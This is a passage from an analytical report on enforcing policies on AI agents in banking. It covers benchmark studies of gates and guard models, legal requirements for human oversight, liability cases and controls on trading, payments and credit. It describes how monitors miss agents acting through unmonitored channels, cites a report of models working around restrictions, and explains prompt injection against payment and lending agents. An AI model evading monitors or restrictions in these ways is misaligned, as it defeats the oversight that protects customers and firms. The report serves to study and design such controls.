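| Missing information | 45.3% | 8.8% | 0.204 | 0.285 |
| Close to a gate's threshold | 46.5% | 25.6% | 0.294 | 0.534 |

When information was missing, the system with gates still gave few empty deferrals, but its accuracy fell sharply. de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González conclude that firms should measure the quality of an agent's reasons separately from its accuracy. This is sensible, but their figures are weaker evidence for gates than they first appear.

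The main problem is that rules also set the test's correct answers. For example, a risk score above 0.85 meant "decline" and one below 0.3 meant "approve". The gates applied similar thresholds to the same numbers, so the test favoured them. The researchers regarded about 60% of the cases as ambiguous, yet their scoring rules still gave each one a single right answer, although real credit decisions have no answer key.

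The gates also can't account for the whole gain in accuracy. The share of correct decisions rose by 48.7 percentage points, from 42.2% to 90.9%. Even if the model had been wrong on every case that the gates later decided, and the gates had been right on all of them, the gain would have been only 32.7 points. The other controls must have added at least 16 points, perhaps by choosing among three candidate answers. The researchers switched those controls off one at a time but didn't report how this affected accuracy.

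Empty deferrals fell because software wrote most of the explanations, and the researchers gave each of these a perfect score without applying the checklist. The software filled in a standard explanation whenever a gate deferred a case. One such explanation lists the file's completeness as 0.112 and the minimum as 0.15, which lets a reviewer see why the case stopped but not which document to ask for. About 41% of the deferrals the model wrote were still empty, so its own explanations had not improved. Since only 7.4% of all deferrals were empty, software must have written roughly four in five of them.

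On normal cases, the fall could also be due to chance (adjusted p = 0.162), because the model rarely deferred when it had only the written policy. The reported uncertainty would be consistent with three empty deferrals out of about 11. The fall was statistically significant only for cases with missing information.

The accuracy figure for those cases probably understates how well the gates performed. The researchers set the correct answers before they removed any information. If a case deserved approval with a complete file, approval remained the correct answer after part of the file was removed, so a sensible deferral counted as a mistake.

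Missing information is still a danger, and the way a rule is written determines what happens when a fact is absent. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a tool that turns written policies into fixed checks on tool calls, and distinguishes two ways of writing a rule. "Block the refund if the account is under fraud investigation" lets the refund through when the fraud flag is missing, whereas "Allow the refund only if the fraud team has cleared the account" blocks it.

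### Why Im's gates had no significant effect

Im also tested gates on the airline and retail tasks of tau2-bench and found no significant effect. Without gates, the agents made a change the task did not allow in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail ones. In the strictest version, a gate checked each proposed change, sent a failed change back for correction up to twice, and ended the conversation if it still failed.

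The gates came closest to showing a benefit with GPT-4.1 mini on the airline tasks. In a run-by-run comparison, 11 forbidden changes occurred only without the gates and four only with them, a difference that chance could explain. With GPT-4.1 on the retail tasks, the gates seemed to do harm. With the gates, 17 runs went from success to failure on Im's basic check of whether a change should have happened, and four went from failure to success. That difference was also not significant after Im corrected for the number of comparisons.

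Santander's gates were fixed rules that compared numbers in a complete record, whereas Im's gate was a guard model, GPT-4.1 mini, that read a shortened version of the conversation. The software cut each message after 800 characters. In one retail conversation, the order's status began at character 950, so the gate rejected a legitimate change five times for lack of evidence. In another, the software had dropped the messages in which the customer proved their identity. Almost 60% of the results from retail tools were longer than the limit, compared with 27.5% in the airline tasks. Im traced the fault in only two conversations and did not measure how much of the overall result it explains, but these cases show how a gate can fail even when the agent and the policy are both right.

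The study is therefore poor evidence against fixed rules. Yu and colleagues tested their own rules on the same benchmark with a different agent. The share of airline account changes that broke the policy clauses they scored fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, and the retail share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The airline agent also made only a third as many changes, so it may have denied customers something they were entitled to.

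Im's other experiment compared ways of checking conversations after they end. A firm without an answer key often asks a language model to read the transcript and judge it. GPT-4.1 mini passed 92.3% of the conversations that the benchmark's own scoring failed. It passed all 11 conversations in which the two human labellers confirmed a forbidden change, and giving it the policy made no difference. A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six of the 11. With the policy in its prompt, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the labellers considered entirely correct.

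A short program with no model in it caught all 11 and failed only two of the 55. It compared whether the task called for a change with whether one had happened. The benchmark specifies which tasks call for a change, but a bank would have to work this out for each type of request. The program also couldn't check whether a change had the right content. The labellers found 53 conversations in which the agent had handled a change wrongly, and the program caught 24 of them.

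### Sharing a policy between code and a model

Code is good at checking exact facts but poor at interpreting conversations, so some researchers combine it with a model. *Think Before You Act: Decision Gate for LLM Agents* describes a system called JevAct. Before the system is used, a language model turns the policy into short programs and yes-or-no questions. When an agent proposes to cancel a flight, for example, the programs check dates and amounts in the airline's records, and a second model estimates the probability that the customer asked for the cancellation. JevAct returns the proposal to the agent if a program finds a violation or if the model's confident answers show that a condition is unmet.

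The researchers tried GPT-4.1 once on each of 50 airline tasks. It completed 50% of them without the gate, 57.1% with the questions alone, 68% with the programs alone and 72% with both. Adding the questions to the programs gained only two tasks, so most of the improvement came from ordinary code. Returning every proposed change once, without checking it, left GPT-4.1 at 50%, but doing the same with another agent, gpt-oss-120b, helped as much as the full gate.

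JevAct's results were less consistent across models. The share of airline tasks completed in all three attempts rose for four of six agents and fell for the other two. On technical support for a phone company, all eight agents improved, by an average of 16.9 points. That gain disappeared when a different model played the customer.

The compiled questions missed many errors because they represented the policy but not the particular customer's request. In a set of 260 proposed changes, 101 were wrong, and the questions found no violation in 42 of those. For example, an agent that refunds £40 when the bank promised £60 has made a mistake, even though it obeyed the £250 limit. JevAct also cannot guarantee that it will block a violation, because after two revisions it lets the agent's next proposal through unchecked.

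Gates that act only when an agent proposes a change have trouble enforcing duties about the order of steps. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turns a policy into a map of the steps that each kind of request requires. After each customer message, a second model identifies which steps are complete and sends the agent instructions for what to do next. With GPT-5.4 as both the agent and the second model, the share of phone-support tasks completed in all four attempts rose from 19.3% to 61.4%. The share rose from 46.0% to 62.0% on airline tasks. On retail tasks it rose from 59.6% to 61.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

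The phone company's policy probably explains the difference. More than half of its requirements concern the order of steps, compared with less than 5% in the other two policies. The agent often guides customers through changes on their own phones, so it may make no tool call that a gate could block. A related system that checked only proposed changes reached 20.2% on the same tasks.

Blocking also can't make an agent take an action it has skipped. The access-control engine in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) enforces duties stated with "must" only as permissions. Under a rule that a bank's agent must send the customer a decision letter, such an engine would let the agent send the letter but would do nothing if it never did.

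Kang and colleagues also tested a guard made entirely of fixed code on the airline tasks. In single attempts, it raised the success rate from 86.5% to 96.9% on requests the agent should refuse, but cut it from 43.3% to 21.2% on changes the policy allowed. That loss was larger than the one FORGE's milder policy caused on AgentDojo. PolicyGuide achieved 97.9% on the requests to refuse and 58.7% on the allowed changes.

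PolicyGuide does not guarantee compliance, however. It removes the first unauthorised change after each customer message, but the change goes through if the agent tries again before the next one. If the checking model fails, the agent continues without it. Kang and colleagues call the system "a probabilistic aid" and warn that it "should not be the sole control for high-stakes actions". A bank could use it to guide an agent through a complaint while keeping the £250 limit in the payment system.

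### How enforcement fails

A correct machine-readable rule can become wrong when the regulation behind it changes. The FCA's chapter of complaints rules, *DISP 1 Treating complainants fairly*, changed on 1 June 2026, and another version was due on 15 July. Some updates don't affect anything that software checks, but someone has to read each one to find out. If nobody does, the software will go on applying the old rule. Giving each rule a named owner and a review date would help.

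To measure how often a model makes errors when turning prose into rules, Yu and colleagues had one translate the airline and retail policies five times each. They found that 29 of the 79 proposed airline rules (36.7%) and seven of the 53 proposed retail rules (13.2%) could not work properly. The retail policy told the agent to verify the customer's identity first, so one proposed rule blocked every tool until the customer was verified. This included the tools needed for verification, so no conversation could have continued. Another rule would have required the customer's consent before the agent looked up a flight. A larger model made some of the same kinds of mistake, and one of its rules would have blocked every action.

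Software can find such faults by comparing each rule with the list of available tools. A rule that works but has the wrong meaning is harder to find. The phone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The translation prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they make sense. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

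A replay of that kind reveals rules that block too much, but not a rule that has lost a condition and now allows too much, because such a rule blocks nothing in the recordings. Translating the rules back into prose may help catch such errors. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies*, a check of this kind found 26 of 31 remaining errors. In the five it missed, the rule had lost a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close to the original wording, and a tired reviewer might miss those too. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) warns that ambiguous or context-dependent language can produce incomplete or incorrect rules, and recommends human oversight of the translation where the stakes are high.

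Enforcement also fails when an agent can act through a channel that the monitor doesn't cover. Kang and colleagues prove that even a perfect checker can guarantee correct procedure only if it runs before every action that could be the first breach. A check on refunds doesn't stop an agent from telling a customer in a chat message to cancel a direct debit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that the company's models had sometimes worked around restrictions. A bank should therefore list everything the agent can reach and remove access to what it doesn't need, instead of assuming that the agent will keep to the monitored channels.

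Free text is the hardest channel to control because the agent needs it to do its job. Yu and colleagues leave rules about what an agent may say outside the scope of their tool. A program can search a letter for account numbers or forbidden phrases, and it can insert approved paragraphs. It can't recognise every misleading promise, since a sentence such as "you should have the money soon" may be true for one customer and false for the next. A guard model can check meaning, but Im's results suggest that it may pass almost everything, while a stronger model given the policy may also reject most of the good work. Before sending a letter that could cause a customer to lose money or a legal right, the bank still needs a person to read it.

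## What the law requires of a human, and who is liable

Several laws give people a right to human involvement in a decision, so a bank may need a person even where software could decide correctly. The broadest cover decisions that seriously affect an individual. They would cover a decision by the bank's agent to refuse someone a loan, but probably not most £400 refunds.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act reserves many of its strictest duties for high-risk systems, which include those that assess whether a person qualifies for credit. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule on human oversight. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

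- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A lender could therefore let an agent decide on loans, as long as someone monitored it and could stop it or reverse its decisions.

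Article 14 lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, specify them for the business that uses it (the deployer), or do both. Recital 73, which explains the article, mentions built-in limits that the system cannot override. A fixed ceiling on loans could therefore count towards compliance, but it would not be enough by itself, because people must still be able to understand the system and intervene.

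The duty on automation bias looks weak. *Automation bias in the AI Act* notes that it is hard to enforce, and argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Experiments also cast doubt on it, since programmers whom Dissanayake and colleagues had warned about silent defects still missed most of them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that traditional compliance tests cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective. For example, it is much easier for an inspector to confirm that a system has a stop button than that someone would press it in time.

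These duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

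### When a person only endorses a score

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

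The leading judgment on Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU's highest court, the CJEU. Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency what data it held, it disclosed her score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal how it weighted the data, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

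The CJEU held that SCHUFA's score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

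A bank therefore cannot assume that an employee's signature puts a decision outside Article 22. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the judgment covers banks whose staff take part in the decision but nearly always follow the score. The same reasoning might apply to an agent whose recommendations staff almost always accept. This is less certain when the bank runs the agent itself, because the bank can obtain the information the applicant needs, so the gap that worried the court does not arise.

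The result depended on a factual finding about how lenders used the score, as Verfassungsblog (2023) notes. A bank could try to show that its own staff use an agent's recommendation differently. A record of the documents they opened, their reasons, and how many planted errors they caught would be better evidence than their rate of agreement, which would not settle the matter. European guidance, as the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) summarised it in a blog post, requires reviewers to weigh up the recommendation and to have the authority and competence to go against it.

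### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK inherited Article 22 but has replaced it. Since 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has allowed firms to make most significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Firms must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they want it.

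The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explained this test in draft guidance in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

- assess the decision before it takes effect
- consider the relevant data
- understand the system's logic and limitations
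- have the authority to change the result.

The ICO expects human involvement in every decision. If staff check one loan refusal in twenty, the other nineteen are still solely automated. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, because the designers finish their work before anyone applies for a loan.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that many employers were failing this test without realising it. In its case study, a recruitment tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. A lender could have the same problem if its staff studied the loans the agent recommended approving but confirmed the refusals in bulk. The ICO lets employers either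 review every decision properly or provide the safeguards for automated ones.

Some uses of fixed rules may fall outside the test. In the ICO's view, software that only applies a simple rule chosen by a person may not be making a decision. Its example is a business that decides in advance which payment cards to accept. The £250 refund limit looks similar. An agent that evaluates a loan applicant is different, even if there is a ceiling on the amount it can lend, because the ceiling limits the harm but no person has considered the applicant.

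The UK rules are stricter for sensitive information, such as health data. Suppose an applicant explains that she missed two payments during cancer treatment. If the agent takes this into account and nobody meaningfully reviews its decision, the bank must meet one of two extra conditions. The first is that she has explicitly consented to the bank using all the data the decision is based on. The second is that the decision is necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law, and also meets a condition of substantial public interest. Agents are especially likely to run into this problem because they read letters and emails, where people volunteer such details. The bank could remove the information before the agent sees it, but it might have helped her case. It would often be simpler to send her application to a person.

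Details of the test may change. The guidance was still a draft in June 2026, ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, and Burges Salmon expected the ICO to publish a statutory code later that year (*Automated decision making*, 2026).

### Federal and state law in the United States

The United States has no general federal law that requires a person to review automated decisions. Older federal laws, such as those on discrimination and credit, apply whether a person or software makes the decision. Colorado and California have gone further, with broad rules due to start on 1 January 2027.

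Colorado repealed its 2024 AI law in May 2026 and replaced it with a narrower one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers decisions about lending, jobs, housing and several other areas. Someone who receives an adverse decision can request "meaningful human review", but the business only has to provide it "to the extent commercially reasonable".

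The statute describes a reviewer much like the one defenders of human review want. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the primary evidence available, and must not "default to the system output". A reviewer who read only the agent's summary of a loan application would probably not qualify if the bank also had the applicant's payslips.

Most of the new duties do not apply to many healthcare organisations or to medical devices under federal oversight, and insurers covered by a separate Colorado law on algorithms generally count as compliant. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticises the law for these broad exemptions and for not letting individuals sue under it. Enforcement may also start late. LawFuel reported in mid-2026 that a court had suspended it until 14 days after a ruling on a request by Elon Musk's xAI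 to block the law, and that xAI would file this request only once the state had finished its detailed rules. The Trump administration is also trying to override state AI laws, and the outcome is uncertain.

The CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) gives the start date for California's rules. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), a decision has human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules do not apply to a business with sufficient human involvement, according to National Law Review.

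Colorado's statute, by contrast, still applies when a person reviews the decision, provided the software's output affected the result and was more than a trivial factor. A bank operating in both states could therefore avoid California's rules by having a careful employee decide every loan, but it could still owe a refused applicant in Colorado a second review.

### Does a reviewer make anyone accountable?

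Defenders of human review want a named person to answer for a decision. One objection is that this person may become a "moral crumple zone", a term the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish explains in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology.

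One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. The pilots made mistakes, but Elish argues that blaming them obscures how automation had left them unprepared. A loan officer who confirms 400 refusals a day could be in a similar position. The officer's name would appear in the log beside every wrong refusal, even though the bank chose the agent and set the daily target.

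Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them. The policies can also do harm, because the promise of oversight makes a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to use and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the person operating it. Green proposes requiring institutions to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that their planned oversight works. The justification and evidence would then undergo democratic review before the algorithm is adopted.

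Green objects to relying on untested reviewers to prevent mistakes, and the catch rates in the experiments with AI agents support this objection. One reply is that removing the reviewer would leave a wrongly refused applicant with nobody to appeal to. This is a good reason to keep appeals, but it does not answer the objection.

A better reply is to make the firm responsible for the conditions in which reviewers work. Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under the GDPR, the organisation that controls the data must be able to show that it complies. UK financial regulation holds senior managers accountable, and they have far more power over staffing and targets than a loan officer does.

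Under Colorado's law, a court hearing a discrimination claim must allocate fault between the system's developer and its deployer according to their relative fault. With limited exceptions, neither can use a contract to pass on liability for its own discrimination. Using automated technology is also not a defence to a claim.

These rules make it harder for a firm to defend itself by pointing to the reviewer, but none of them stops it from disciplining a reviewer for mistakes that the firm's own targets made likely. Accountability is more useful when it falls on someone who can change the system, so a named senior manager is usually a better choice than the reviewer.

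### Who has had to pay

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled on an error by the airline's chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page on the airline's website stated that customers could not apply after travelling, and Air Canada refused to pay.

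Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

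The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave information. The reasoning would still apply to an agent that takes actions, since a firm has even more control over an agent it has given access to its payment system. The tribunal based liability on a lack of reasonable care, and a firm could try to show such care through human review, built-in enforcement or both. But the control would have to address the actual mistake; a limit on refunds would not have stopped the chatbot from misstating the fare rules.

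In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleged that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him after he applied for more than 100 jobs through its recruitment platform and was rejected each time. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed part of the claim to proceed on the theory that Workday was an "agent" of the employers in the legal sense, because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated, but its ruling suggests that a vendor may share liability when its software does work that a client's staff used to do.

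### Can a firm rely on enforcement alone?

A lender might let an agent decide every application, use software to keep it within fixed limits, and employ nobody to review its decisions. Whether the law allows this depends on where the applicant lives.

| Law | Is enforcement alone enough? | What people must still do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (credit from December 2027) | No | Monitor the system, and be able to override and stop it |
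| GDPR, Article 22 | No, if the lender relies on a contract or consent | Intervene when an applicant asks |
| UK 2025 Act | No | Intervene when an applicant asks, and review some decisions that use sensitive data |
| Colorado (from January 2027) | Only if review is not commercially reasonable | Review adverse decisions on request |
| California (from January 2027) | Possibly, if the lender meets the duties for automated decisions | Depends on how it handles opt-outs and appeals |
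| US federal law | Yes, as far as any general rule is concerned | Nothing in general, though sector rules may differ |

Under the GDPR, a national law that authorises automated decisions must provide its own safeguards. The CJEU held in SCHUFA that these include at least a right to human intervention, so people are still needed when national law authorises the decisions.

Most of these laws therefore require a person to be available, but not to approve every decision. Reviewing decisions only on request takes far less time. If the lender receives 10,000 applications a month and refuses 3,000, and 2% of those refused request a review, the 60 reviews take 20 hours a month at 20 minutes each. Reviewing all 10,000 applications would take more than 3,300 hours.

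Review on request also misses most mistakes. If 5% of the refusals are wrong, 150 people a month should have received a loan. Even if all 60 requests came from those people and the reviewer corrected every case, the other 90 would still not get a loan.

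## Finance: trading, payments, credit and advice

A large bank may trade shares, move customers' money, decide on loans and advise on pensions. It answers to regulators for all of this, but one control won't suit every activity. A share order can cause damage in less than a second, while a pension recommendation can wait a day for someone to read it. A borrower who is refused a loan may also have a legal right to know why.

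### How much freedom firms give their agents

In October 2026 the Bank of England and the FCA published a joint survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full survey, which included detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

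| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, but need human approval for some actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

A firm can appear in several rows because it may run several agents. Twice as many firms had agents that act within predefined rules as had agents that need approval for some actions, and about two firms (2%) had agents with broad autonomy. The most common agents write code or help staff with office work, so these figures don't mean that banks trust rules to control an agent that handles customers' money. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

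Some of the largest trading firms are just as cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

The regulators present these self-reported results as evidence about the participating firms, not the whole sector. Even so, the results suggest that a firm may have a rule for its AI agent without knowing whether the rule works. While 94% of firms had company-wide AI policies or standards, DIGIT reports that only about half carried out ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms considered highly important. Only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances, according to 凤凰网.

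### Trading: checks before every order

Share trading relied on automatic limits long before AI agents existed. Exchanges accept orders only from members, so other traders send theirs through a broker. Some brokers used to let fast-trading clients send orders to the exchange under the broker's name without any check on the way. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this practice in 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. A broker's systems must now reject an order before it reaches the exchange if:

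- it would take the client or the broker past a credit or capital limit set in advance
- its price or size is outside set bounds, or it appears to be a duplicate
- the client is not allowed to trade that security
- it comes from a person or account that the broker has not authorised.

If a client has used $4.8 million of a $5 million limit, an order for another $300,000 fails, whether it comes from a person, a conventional trading program or an AI agent. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, so a client cannot loosen the limits on its own orders. The design is close to Anderson's reference monitor, because every order must pass a simple check that the trader cannot alter.

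Under the rule, nobody has to approve individual orders, but someone still has to choose the limits. Surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately after they happen, and the broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, showed in 2012 what can happen when a firm relies on people to notice a trading error. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight was installing new software on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused a switch that had once turned it on. When the market opened on 1 August, orders sent to that server activated the old function, which kept sending orders to the exchange even after it had bought or sold enough.

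In about 45 minutes, Knight's system handled 212 customer orders and made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and the firm lost over $460 million. That averages about 1,500 trades a second and $10 million a minute. If the loss had built up evenly, the firm would have lost about $50 million even if someone had found the fault and stopped it within five minutes.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them as they arrived. Once trading went wrong, staff made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which caused those servers to make the same error.

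Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but no software used it to stop orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion it had sold without owning. A monitoring screen displayed the firm's positions, but it raised no automatic alarm, so it depended on a person watching. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under the market access rule.

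The faulty program was ordinary code, so the case doesn't show how often an AI agent would fail. But it is good evidence for automatic limits, because a working limit on the account would have stopped the orders whatever their cause. It is also a warning to any bank that writes a limit into a policy document or an agent's prompt and assumes it will be enforced.

Automatic limits are much weaker against harm that appears only across many orders. 凤凰网 describes Wharton School simulations in which AI trading programs that never communicated could gradually arrive at manipulated prices by responding to one another's trades. Each order could be small enough to pass every check. Finding the pattern requires monitoring many orders over time, and someone may then have to decide whether it amounts to manipulation.

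The UK's Financial Policy Committee has examined what might happen if many AI agents at different firms respond to the same information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), and the Bank of England warns that they could amplify price swings. A broker's software can check that its own client is within the limits, but it cannot detect that agents at ten other firms are selling for the same reason. Exchanges therefore need their own controls, such as the US rule that pauses share trading if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close.

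The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents show how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them. This supports the trading firms' caution. A limit can cap the loss from a bad decision, but it doesn't improve the decision.

### Payments: spending caps and signed mandates

The simplest control on a payment agent is a spending cap. As with refunds, the bank needs to cap the total as well as each payment. It can also restrict the agent to payees the customer has already approved.

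Caps are less useful for proving that the customer wanted a payment. This is a problem when the agent belongs to the customer, because the bank sees only the instruction, not the conversation that led to it. One solution is a signed mandate, a digital record of what the customer has authorised. In September 2025, Google and more than 60 other organisations launched a version of this called the Agent Payments Protocol.

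Suppose a customer wants an agent to buy a washing machine for no more than £450 by Friday. The agent's software puts these conditions into a structured record and shows it to the customer, who approves it on their phone. The phone signs the record with a secret key that the agent cannot use. When the agent finds a machine, the seller or payment company checks the signature with the matching public key and compares the purchase with the conditions. If anyone has changed £450 to £650 in the record, the signature check fails.

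In the protocol's original design, a customer who is present can instead sign for the exact basket, which is human review of a single purchase. Signing the conditions in advance is closer to writing a rule, though the customer writes it, not the bank.

The signature is a strong defence against prompt injection that tries to raise the limit. A web page might convince the agent that the customer has agreed to pay more, but the agent still can't produce the customer's signature. It is a weaker defence against a page that steers the agent to a dishonest seller charging £449. The mandate also won't stop the agent from buying a machine too wide for the customer's kitchen, unless the customer specified the width. Customers may write mandates as carelessly as they approve prompts. Someone tired of being asked could sign for "anything useful under £1,000", and the software would enforce that mandate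 as written.

A valid signature may not settle who pays when something goes wrong. A UK bank must usually refund a payment that its customer did not authorise. The bank could argue that the mandate shows the customer authorised the purchase of the washing machine. The customer could reply that they authorised a search within certain limits and never agreed to buy from that seller.

According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA has told firms that before they accept payments from AI agents, they should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept these payments at all, and what liabilities they would take on. The regulator plans a framework that covers agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's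 *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

Mandates protect individual customers, but they do not address the wider risk of many agents moving money at once. Mills suggests that if enough people delegated their finances, agents could continuously move money in search of better terms, which could in theory change pricing and products in markets such as savings. If 100,000 customers' agents each moved £5,000 out of the same bank in one evening, the bank would lose £500 million of deposits, even though every customer had authorised the transfer. The bank could limit transfers to slow the outflow, but this would restrict customers' access to their own money.

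### Credit: giving the real reason for a refusal

Spending caps do not address a lender's duty to explain refusals when an agent assesses loan applications. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific main reasons or tell them that they can ask for those reasons. Saying that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards or didn't reach the required score isn't enough. The reasons must be the ones that actually affected the decision.

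In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders using AI that they could not pick the nearest reason from a standard form if that reason did not accurately describe the decision. The bureau withdrew this guidance in May 2025, but the underlying requirement remains in Regulation B and was not changed by amendments in 2026 (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026, *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*).

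Software can block a refusal letter that gives no reason, but checking that a stated reason is the real one is much harder. Suppose an agent retrieves another person's credit file by mistake, sees several missed payments and refuses the loan. It then writes that the applicant's debts are too high for her income. Her debts may well be high, so a reviewer would find the letter plausible even though it gives the wrong reason. She might spend a year paying off her debts without learning that the lender used the wrong file.

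Guda and colleagues ran into related problems when they used agents to check the identity of people applying for a consumer credit product. The agents completed about four in five cases on the same day, where staff had previously taken several days. The team needed to be able to reconstruct from a single case number which factors had decided the outcome, and to tell whether the agents had applied the current policy. In practice, this mattered more than whether each action was authorised, which was the question they had learned to ask from security research.

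Internal audit found two of the most serious failures. In one, an old policy was still among the documents the agents searched, so they kept demanding extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. A permission check would not have prevented this, because the agents were allowed to demand those checks. In the other, the system had logged the agents' tool calls, but nobody could trace them to specific decisions.

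The system's design made its decisions hard to reconstruct. One agent fetched documents, another combined their contents, and a third piece of software turned the result into an outcome. A log of each model's input and output would not show how a fact in a document had led to a refusal, so Guda and colleagues had to record the messages between the agents. None of the agent software they used produced an adequate record without extra work.

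They also explain why prompt injection is a lasting problem for a lender. If a false value hidden in an application changes the decision, the lender may send a refusal letter that gives the wrong reasons. The lender has then broken the rules on refusals, in addition to being attacked, and it needs good records to find everyone affected. The team reduced the risk by giving the model only selected fields instead of whole documents, but a crafted value in one of those fields could still reach it.

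The agents in this deployment used accounts with far more access than any of their tasks required. Routine access reviews recorded this as a control failure, even though nobody had attacked the system.

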